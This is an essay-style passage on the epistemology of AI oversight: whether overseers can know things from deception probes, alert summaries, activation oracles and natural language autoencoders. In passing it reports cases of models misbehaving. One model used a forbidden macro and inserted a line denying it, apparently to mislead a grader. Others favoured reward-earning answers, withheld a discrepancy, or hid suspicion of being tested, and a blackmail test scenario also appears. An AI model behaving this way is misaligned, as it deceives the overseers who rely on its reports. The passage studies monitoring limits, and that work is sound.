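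Designers often try to make their products transparent, so that people can use them without noticing them. In 2019, a defender of the extended mind argued that designers should be wary of doing this with devices that use AI, because such devices may classify things differently from their users. In 2013, for example, researchers found that a network trained to recognise cars failed to recognise some pictures of cars after they made changes too small for a person to see. If a device like that guided someone's decisions without her noticing it, she could gradually adopt its classifications as her own. And if the device counted as part of her mind, she might also be responsible for them.

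Clark discusses a belt that continuously signals the direction of magnetic north to its wearer. It seems harmless for the wearer to stop noticing the belt, since she and its makers mean the same thing by "north". But a deception probe may have learned to detect something other than what its developers mean by "deceptive". Suppose the display turns sentences red when the probe flags them, and the probe usually flags characters who lie in murder-mystery games. After a year, an overseer might think of role-play as mildly dishonest, without being able to say when she started to.

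The philosopher who gave this warning didn't want devices to interrupt people all the time. Spoken directions from a map app get a driver's attention while she keeps driving, and she can ignore them if they would take her into a river. A similar display for an overseer might show a sentence in red, along with its score and the kind of lie in the training data it most resembles, so that she could occasionally disagree with the display.

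Isaac Record and Boaz Miller think that drivers shouldn't automatically trust their phones. According to NDPR (2018), an online journal of philosophy book reviews, they argue that people have a responsibility to check their tools, especially when the stakes are high, and that automatic trust is therefore a bad test of whether something is part of the mind. The stakes are presumably high for an overseer who has to decide whether a company should keep using a model.

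### Three overseers

Imagine three overseers who use the same probe. Ada checks every score before she believes it. Beth has worked for years with the display that turns sentences red, and no longer notices the display itself. Carol has an implant she knows nothing about, which makes her believe that the model is deceiving someone whenever the probe flags a reply.

Heersmink, in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, proposes eight ways in which a tool can be more or less integrated with its user. Heersmink (2016) applies similar ideas to biologists and their laboratory instruments, and adds that it matters how easily users can alter the information. One of the eight dimensions is reliability, which is the same for all three overseers because they share a probe. They differ on the other seven:

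| | Ada, who checks each score | Beth, practised with a display | Carol, with an implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Two-way when she has conversations rerun | Mostly from the display to her | From the implant to her |
| Durability (how lasting the pairing is) | As long as each review | Years of daily use | Permanent |
| Trust | Only after checking | Automatic | Automatic, though she doesn't know there is anything to trust |
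| Procedural transparency (how effortless the tool is to use) | Low | High | Complete |
| Informational transparency (how effortless its output is to interpret) | Low, since she has to recall what 0.75 means | High | Complete |
| Individualisation (how far the tool is tailored to her) | Low | Moderate | High |
| Transformation (how much it has changed her thinking) | Little | She reads conversations differently | She has beliefs that she can't account for |

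Carol's probe is the best integrated on most of these dimensions, and Ada's is the worst. But Carol, who is in nearly the same position as Truetemp, has the weakest claim to knowledge. Closer integration doesn't by itself make a tool a better source of knowledge, particularly if much of that integration is untested trust.

Ada's claim depends on what she checks. If she recalculates each score, she confirms only the claim about the score. J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup raise a related problem about Otto, who can't use his notebook to establish that the notebook is reliable. If Ada instead looks up which programs the assistant ran, she deserves a good deal of credit for concluding that its statement about the tests was false, but she is then using the probe only as a lead.

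Carol might come to know things through her implant in time. Pritchard considers a man who wakes from a coma with a temperature device that his doctors have fitted without telling him. At first he doesn't know what the temperature is, but after about three years it becomes more plausible that he does. By then, the beliefs he gets from the device have generally agreed with his other beliefs, and he would have noticed if they hadn't. Palermos agrees, and adds that the man has had time to learn how his movements affect the readings. If he felt cold while standing next to a fire, he would suspect that something was wrong.

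Carol can't check her implant the way the man with the temperature device can check his by standing next to a fire. If her implant started producing beliefs at random, most of them would still fit everything else she knew, because a convincing lie and an honest answer can look the same from outside. Three years without an obvious conflict would therefore be much weaker evidence for her than for him. Heersmink observes that people often use tools because the tools can do what their brains can't. This is why a deception probe is worth having, but it also means that Carol has no sense of her own to check its results against.

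Beth is the hardest case. She may have learned to sense when the display is wrong, as an experienced nurse learns which alarms to take seriously, or she may only have become used to the colour red. Ben Kotzee, whose view NDPR also describes, thinks people deserve credit for learning to use a technology correctly, not for how thoroughly it has become part of them. By that standard, we need to know whether Beth's years with the display have taught her to use it correctly.

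### Does a probe give enough feedback to learn from?

Travis finds out at once if his device is wrong about a chair, because he bumps into it or lands on the floor. Temp finds out about Wednesdays more slowly, when his plans fail. The woman's brain was able to learn to disregard the thermometer only because bad readings had noticeable effects. Even Clark's unconscious checking depends on mistakes having some effect that the brain can register.

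A probe's mistakes can easily go unnoticed. The imaginary probe flags 95% of deceptive outputs and 1% of honest ones, and we again assume that 1 output in 10,000 is deceptive. If Beth investigates 100 flagged outputs a week and always reaches the right verdict, she will find about one deceptive output a week. Only about 1 in 198,000 unflagged outputs is deceptive, so if she also reads 100 of those a week, she will come across one that the probe missed about once in 38 years, and she would still have to recognise it as deceptive.

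So Beth could learn a lot about false alarms and practically nothing about missed lies. Learning about false alarms could even make her worse at her job. After so many, a brain that weights its sources by their reliability would learn to pay little attention to the colour red. On Clark's account, this would be a sensible response to an unreliable source, but Beth might then ignore the one flag in a hundred that was right.

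Airport baggage screening has the same problem, because guns are rare and the work is dull. Wheeler discusses Krist Vaesen's example of Sissi, who operates a baggage scanner. Her new scanner occasionally inserts a false image of something suspicious, and she clicks on it to find out whether it is real. This keeps her alert, and one day she spots a real gun that she would probably have missed with the old scanner. Vaesen concludes that Sissi knows there is a gun in the bag, but that the credit belongs to the technology or to whoever installed it, so a person can know something without deserving credit for it. Wheeler answers that Sissi does deserve the credit if the scanner is part of her extended mind. If it is only an aid, the ability condition may need to be loosened somewhat, though he thinks such cases are unusual.

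Whoever deserves the credit, Beth's company could use the scanners' method. Engineers could plant lies in the conversations she reviews and show her the answer after each one. Some could be lies that the probe misses, which she would otherwise have to wait 38 years to see. They could also plant honest replies that the probe flags, so that she learns to tell when a red sentence is harmless.

Such practice could teach Beth only what the engineers already knew about the planted replies. After a few months, she could become good at judging which red sentences were false, and deserve much of the credit when she was right. But the engineers would still have no reliable labels for what the assistant *intended*. If they labelled its intentions wrongly, she could practise for years and only get better at repeating their mistake.

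## When the overseer sees only a summary or an alert

Beth reads the conversations that her display marks in red, but many overseers will see much less. If a company's assistant writes a million replies a day, nobody can look at all the scores. Software collects them, and a threshold or a language model picks out what seems important. The overseer then gets an email such as "One deceptive reply this week, about software tests," or no email if nothing was picked out. Practising on planted lies wouldn't help this overseer much, because she has no score or sentence to judge.

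### What each step can drop or add

| Step | What it can drop | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which replies and tokens to score | Everything outside the sample | The impression that the figures cover all the traffic |
| Combining scores within a reply | A short lie in a long reply, if the software averages | A flag on a long harmless reply, if it takes the highest score |
| Applying the threshold | The difference between 0.71 and 0.99, and any sign of a 0.69 | The appearance of a clear yes or no |
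| Merging similar alerts | How often something happened | A connection between unrelated replies |
| Selecting and wording | Minor flags and doubts about the probe | A motive or an event that nobody recorded |
| Delivery | Alerts that a filter or a fault holds back | Last week's alert, attached to this week's conversation |

The wording step can do the most harm, because it can introduce a new claim. Suppose the log contains only "score 0.75, topic: software tests". A language model told to make this readable might write that the assistant lied about its tests to please an impatient user, though the log records neither a lie nor a motive.

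*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a real pipeline with several of these steps. The researchers wanted to know how often Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had one language model describe the activations at each token in words. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test. A transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the judging model agreed with them on 97%.

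This pipeline sometimes missed the model's written suspicions that it was being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it has an opportunity to blackmail him. The pipeline found awareness of being tested in fewer of these transcripts than a grader that looked for it in the text. The researchers think this is because the model's remark about a test is a small part of a response that is thousands of tokens long. If the remark fills 100 tokens out of 5,000, there is about a 36% chance that none of the 50 sampled tokens comes from it. Even tokens right next to such remarks produced descriptions with no sign of awareness.

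### What an empty inbox shows

People often reason that if something had happened, they would have heard about it by now. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied this reasoning. It works reasonably well if someone was in a position to find out, would have reported it, and has had enough time to do so, and if the report would have reached them. An overseer who concludes that nothing is wrong because she has received no alerts needs her pipeline to meet all of these conditions.

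Suppose the company scores one conversation in five, the probe flags 95% of the lies in those conversations, and the language model that writes the overseer's email mentions nine flags in ten. If these rates are independent, a lie has a 17% chance of reaching her (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9). Suppose also that she began the week believing there was a 2% chance that the assistant would tell one serious lie. Leaving false alarms aside, if no email reports a flag, her estimate should fall only to about 1.7%. With the same probe, it would have fallen to 0.1% if the company had scored every conversation and sent her every flag.

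An overseer who receives no alerts also can't tell from that alone whether the assistant was honest or the server crashed. A weekly message such as "214,000 conversations scored, no flags" would at least distinguish these cases, provided the software makes a new count each week.

### Jenny and the stranger

When someone in the company writes to the overseer about a flag, any knowledge she gains from the message is knowledge by testimony. In a case Pritchard uses, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. He knows the area, and she believes him. Most of us would say she now knows the way, although the credit for that is mostly his.

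Jenny hasn't checked the directions, but she would hesitate if the stranger seemed drunk or sent her into a river. She also knows that people in a city often know its streets and rarely have a reason to lie about them. Philosophers disagree about how much this background knowledge matters. *Reductionists*, who follow Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker. *Anti-reductionists*, who follow Thomas Reid, think she may believe what she hears unless she has a reason to doubt it.

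Jennifer Lackey gives an example against the more trusting view. Sam sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It looks like a diary in English, and he reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. He has no reason to doubt this, but he doesn't know whether these aliens are honest, whether they write fiction, or whether the words mean what they do in English. It seems unreasonable for him to just believe it.

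An overseer reading a sentence that a language model wrote is better off than Sam, because she can find out who set the model up and how they tested it. But what she knows about people may mislead her. A human analyst who includes a specific detail in a report has usually looked at the case, but a language model can write a detailed account without any basis for the details.

John Hardwig argued in 1985 that experts depend on one another much as Jenny depends on the stranger. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. No one could have carried out the experiment alone, and some authors lacked the expertise to check the others' work. If knowing the result requires having all the evidence oneself, then nobody knows it. Hardwig thought we should instead say either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that only the group knows it.

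In a later paper he wrote that such trust requires the person we rely on to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and to be realistic about the limits of her competence. The overseer could ask whether the analyst who wrote to her meets these conditions. If a language model wrote the email, the overseer can test its competence on old logs, but it is less clear what it would mean for the model to be conscientious.

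### Is the software an instrument or an informant?

Ernest Sosa compared knowledge from instruments with knowledge from testimony. When a gauge indicates that the tank is empty, or someone tells us that the station is on the left, we accept a proposition from a source, and that source must not be one that could easily have misled us. But he also thought that testimony relies on language, which is itself an instrument. We use a speaker's words to find out what she thinks, much as we use a gauge to find out what is in a tank. So we can't base all our trust in instruments on testimony, because understanding testimony already requires trusting an instrument.

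When an analyst writes the weekly email, the overseer learns from it what he believes about the flag. If a language model writes the email, it may not express any belief, and she then has to treat each sentence as an instrument reading and ask how often such sentences are true.

In a second 2022 paper, on instruments, agents and artificial intelligence, Duede considers what kind of trust suits deep learning. Roughly, scientists rely on an instrument because they understand how it works and have calibrated it, and on an expert because of things like her training and record. Deep learning systems resemble both, but Duede argues that our reasons for relying on them can't be reduced to our reasons for relying on either, and that philosophers need a new account of what justifies that reliance. An overseer therefore shouldn't trust the email's author the way she trusts a colleague just because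 it writes like one, or the way she trusts a thermometer just because it is a machine.

### If a device can know, what is left for the overseer?

The layers between the overseer and the model can be an obstacle to knowledge. *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (Alvarado and Humphreys 2017) introduced two terms that help describe this. (This is Rafael Alvarado, not the Alvarado who wrote *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*.) *Thick mediation* is, roughly, the many layers of computation between the world and what a person sees. *Representational opacity* arises when a system represents things in a form that people can't interpret. The paper is about large collections of data, but both ideas fit the toy case. The email comes at the end of many such layers, and the activations (1.5, 0.4, 0.9) are representationally opaque. Putting the result into plain English makes this opacity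 easier to overlook but doesn't remove it.

In "Network Epistemology" (2009), Humphreys went further and proposed a definition of knowledge for computational devices. Under this definition, a device can know the state of a system even if no person does. The monitoring program could then know that the probe scored 0.75 before anyone opened the email.

It wouldn't follow that the program knows the assistant deceived someone. Like the Martian with the probe in his head, the program detects only vocabulary if the probe responds to vocabulary.

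If the probe does respond to deception and the program knows that the assistant deceived someone, the overseer can learn this from the program, much as Jenny learns the way from the stranger. To do so, she would need to know something about how reliable the program is and what its alerts mean. She would also have to decide what the company should do about a deceptive assistant. Humphreys's proposal allows someone else to read the scores, but this overseer already wasn't reading them.

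### Tools that describe activations in words

A linear probe outputs a number for one fixed question. Some newer tools produce sentences instead, so an overseer can read their output without special training, and a program can paste it straight into a report.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An *activation oracle* receives a question, such as "Is this statement true?", along with some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

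h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector is as long as the one already there. The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no classifications, and others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the recorded tokens. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more recent training method that devotes three quarters of the training to describing users and predicting surrounding text.

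Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The best oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An overseer who believed every answer from the best oracle would still be wrong about four times in five. The oracles also were not trained to express uncertainty, so they often gave an answer when they had little evidence for it.

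A question can also prompt an oracle to invent something. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also identifies the opposite fault, which is giving answers too general to disprove. It suggests that part of the cause is training on questions whose answers often can't easily be recovered from the activations, which would teach an oracle to guess.

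#### Descriptions that identify an activation without being true

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, don't need a question. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation h. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. If its attempt is ĥ, the verbaliser's reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

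so a description earns more the closer ĥ is to h. Nobody has to know what the activation means, which avoids the need for labels, but nothing in the reward requires the description to be true.

The verbaliser also needs some initial training, or it writes nonsense. For this training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read text and describe what a language model reading it must be "thinking about". They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". A verbaliser that later describes a model as suspecting or planning something may have picked up some of that vocabulary from this training.

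*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other organisations' models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model was reading. In a separate example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered three different names, all wrong. The descriptions were still useful, because a reader who saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

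The percentages of unsupported claims don't measure how often the tools are wrong about the model's own state. If a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, and the description mentions this suspicion, the claim counts as unsupported because the suspicion isn't in the text. But the invented names show that a specific detail can still be wrong.

A description of an activation can get details wrong and still be good enough to reconstruct the activation. The philosopher Keith Donnellan pointed out that someone at a party can ask "Who is the man drinking a martini?" and pick out the right man, even if his glass contains water. In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true descriptions of activations beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But they beat fluent versions of themselves with one, two or four claims falsified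 only 56% to 64% of the time, when chance would be 50%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also distinguishes between a description being true and being good enough for reconstruction, and examines what happens when people pass such descriptions on to others.

Developers can reward accurate descriptions directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used a language model to reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise claims that the text contradicted. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. Doing it only for a short period at the end made the checkable claims much more accurate without making the descriptions vaguer or more hedged. This method can't directly correct claims about what the model intends, because there is no text to check them against.

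#### Checking claims about what a model believes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions tracked Opus 4.6's suspicions of being tested. They changed things that should have made the model more or less suspicious, such as rewriting chemistry exam questions as messages from someone working in a laboratory. Across eleven tests, more realistic prompts produced as many signs of awareness as the originals or fewer, though some differences were small enough to be noise. The pipeline flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The researchers conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, but that a flag rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

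Another of their cases shows how a summary could mislead an overseer. Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers thought the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive anyone. A second method suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A summary that reported "signs of deception during tool use" would be accurate, but it would suggest that the model had planned to deceive, a conclusion the researchers rejected.

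Human writers can strengthen a claim in the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short public account of the work, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", although the researchers warn that individual claims in their descriptions may be false.

### What an outsider can check in a system card

AI companies report such findings in system cards, documents that describe a new model and the tests it went through. The 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview includes an example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead that grader, though its output never mentioned one.

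| Claim | Can an outside reader check it? |
|---|---|
| The script uses a macro and contains a line denying it | Yes, if the published extract shows both, but she must trust that the extract is accurate |
| The tool produced these descriptions from the model's activations | No, because she has neither the activations nor the tool trained on them |
| The published descriptions are typical of what the tool produced | No, unless Anthropic also publishes the ones it left out |
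| Tools of this kind reveal useful information | Partly, by testing them on models whose weights are public |
| The model meant to mislead a grader | No, and Anthropic's researchers can only infer it too |

Lek and colleagues ran the kind of test that the fourth row describes, using training code that Anthropic had released to train new autoencoders on three open models. On two measures of usefulness, their results roughly matched those Anthropic had reported for Claude. But they found that unsupported claims and poor writing increased together as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same. These results give an outsider a better idea of how far to trust the method, but they don't confirm any particular statement about Mythos Preview.

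An outsider can also try to reproduce a model's behaviour. In a related experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even one. They report that the effect depends on the exact settings and doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model. A reader who tried it and got an odd number couldn't tell whether the original result was a fluke or her settings differed.

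Only people with access to a model's training data can confirm some of the best evidence for these tools. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in its training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

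### What a court could verify

A court can demand records that an ordinary reader can't. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) considers how US courts should review government agencies that use AI, for instance to decide who receives a benefit. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. More speculatively, he suggests that if interpretability methods become reliable, courts could verify that an agency carried out appropriate interpretability analysis and that technical experts reviewed it, much as they now do with scientific evidence.

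A court that did this would know that the analysis and the review took place, but not whether the findings were true. Caputo accepts that courts can't verify whether an agency's documentation is accurate or its procedures adequate, so he wants auditors inside and outside the agency, with a central body for the most important systems. He warns that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they check. The judge would be relying on auditors who rely on tests, the kind of dependence Hardwig described.

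Caputo replies that people can test this chain of trust against outcomes. That is plausible for benefit decisions, because a wrongly refused claimant can often prove the mistake with documents. It is less plausible for a finding that a model intended to deceive, because there may never be an outcome that shows whether the finding was right.

A court would also need to look beyond the reviewers' signatures. Because people tend to defer to automated recommendations, Caputo suggests checking how quickly officials approve these recommendations and how often they overrule them. If a reviewer approved 300 interpretability findings in an hour, the record would show that a review took place, but it would be weak evidence that the reviewer had thought about the findings.

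### What scores, logs and repeat runs would add

Caputo suggests that if a company claims its system is a trade secret, courts could order it to give the material to the other side's experts in confidence. An overseer could ask her own company for similar access, though how much she would gain depends on what material she receives.

With raw scores, she could tell whether the toy probe's flag was a narrow one and, if she also had the activations and weights, confirm the score claim. But a number isn't always informative. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech asked four oracles to name secret words and state their confidence from 0 to 100, and the stated confidence was not a useful guide. One oracle reported 100% confidence both when it correctly named "blue" and when it got the word wrong. It was also more confident on average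 when it was wrong. Hardwig would say that it lacks a realistic sense of its own limits.

Logs would help more if the overseer currently sees only a summary. Even a complete log can't improve the probe, but she could use it to check how many conversations the software scored, which flags it left out of the email, and whether anyone or anything added a motive, instead of trusting the summary.

Running a linear probe again adds almost no information, because it does the same arithmetic each time. Repeat runs are more useful for tools that write descriptions, because these choose their words partly at random. Torrielli and colleagues asked each oracle the same question twenty times and measured confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common answer. In the "blue" example, this measure was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. It was the best calibrated of the methods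 they tried when the oracle had to answer in its own words.

Agreement among an oracle's answers is weaker evidence if one mistake could affect all of them, as with probes trained on the same examples. An oracle that learned to guess from bad training questions might make the same guess twenty times.

Torrielli and colleagues found that asking the oracle repeatedly worked less well than giving it a list of the 20 possible words and having it score each one. Scoring the list made every oracle more accurate and more than doubled the accuracy of one. An overseer could do the same with a short list of explanations for the assistant's claim about its tests, such as a lie, a mistake or a habit from training. But the oracle would have to choose one of them, even if none was correct.
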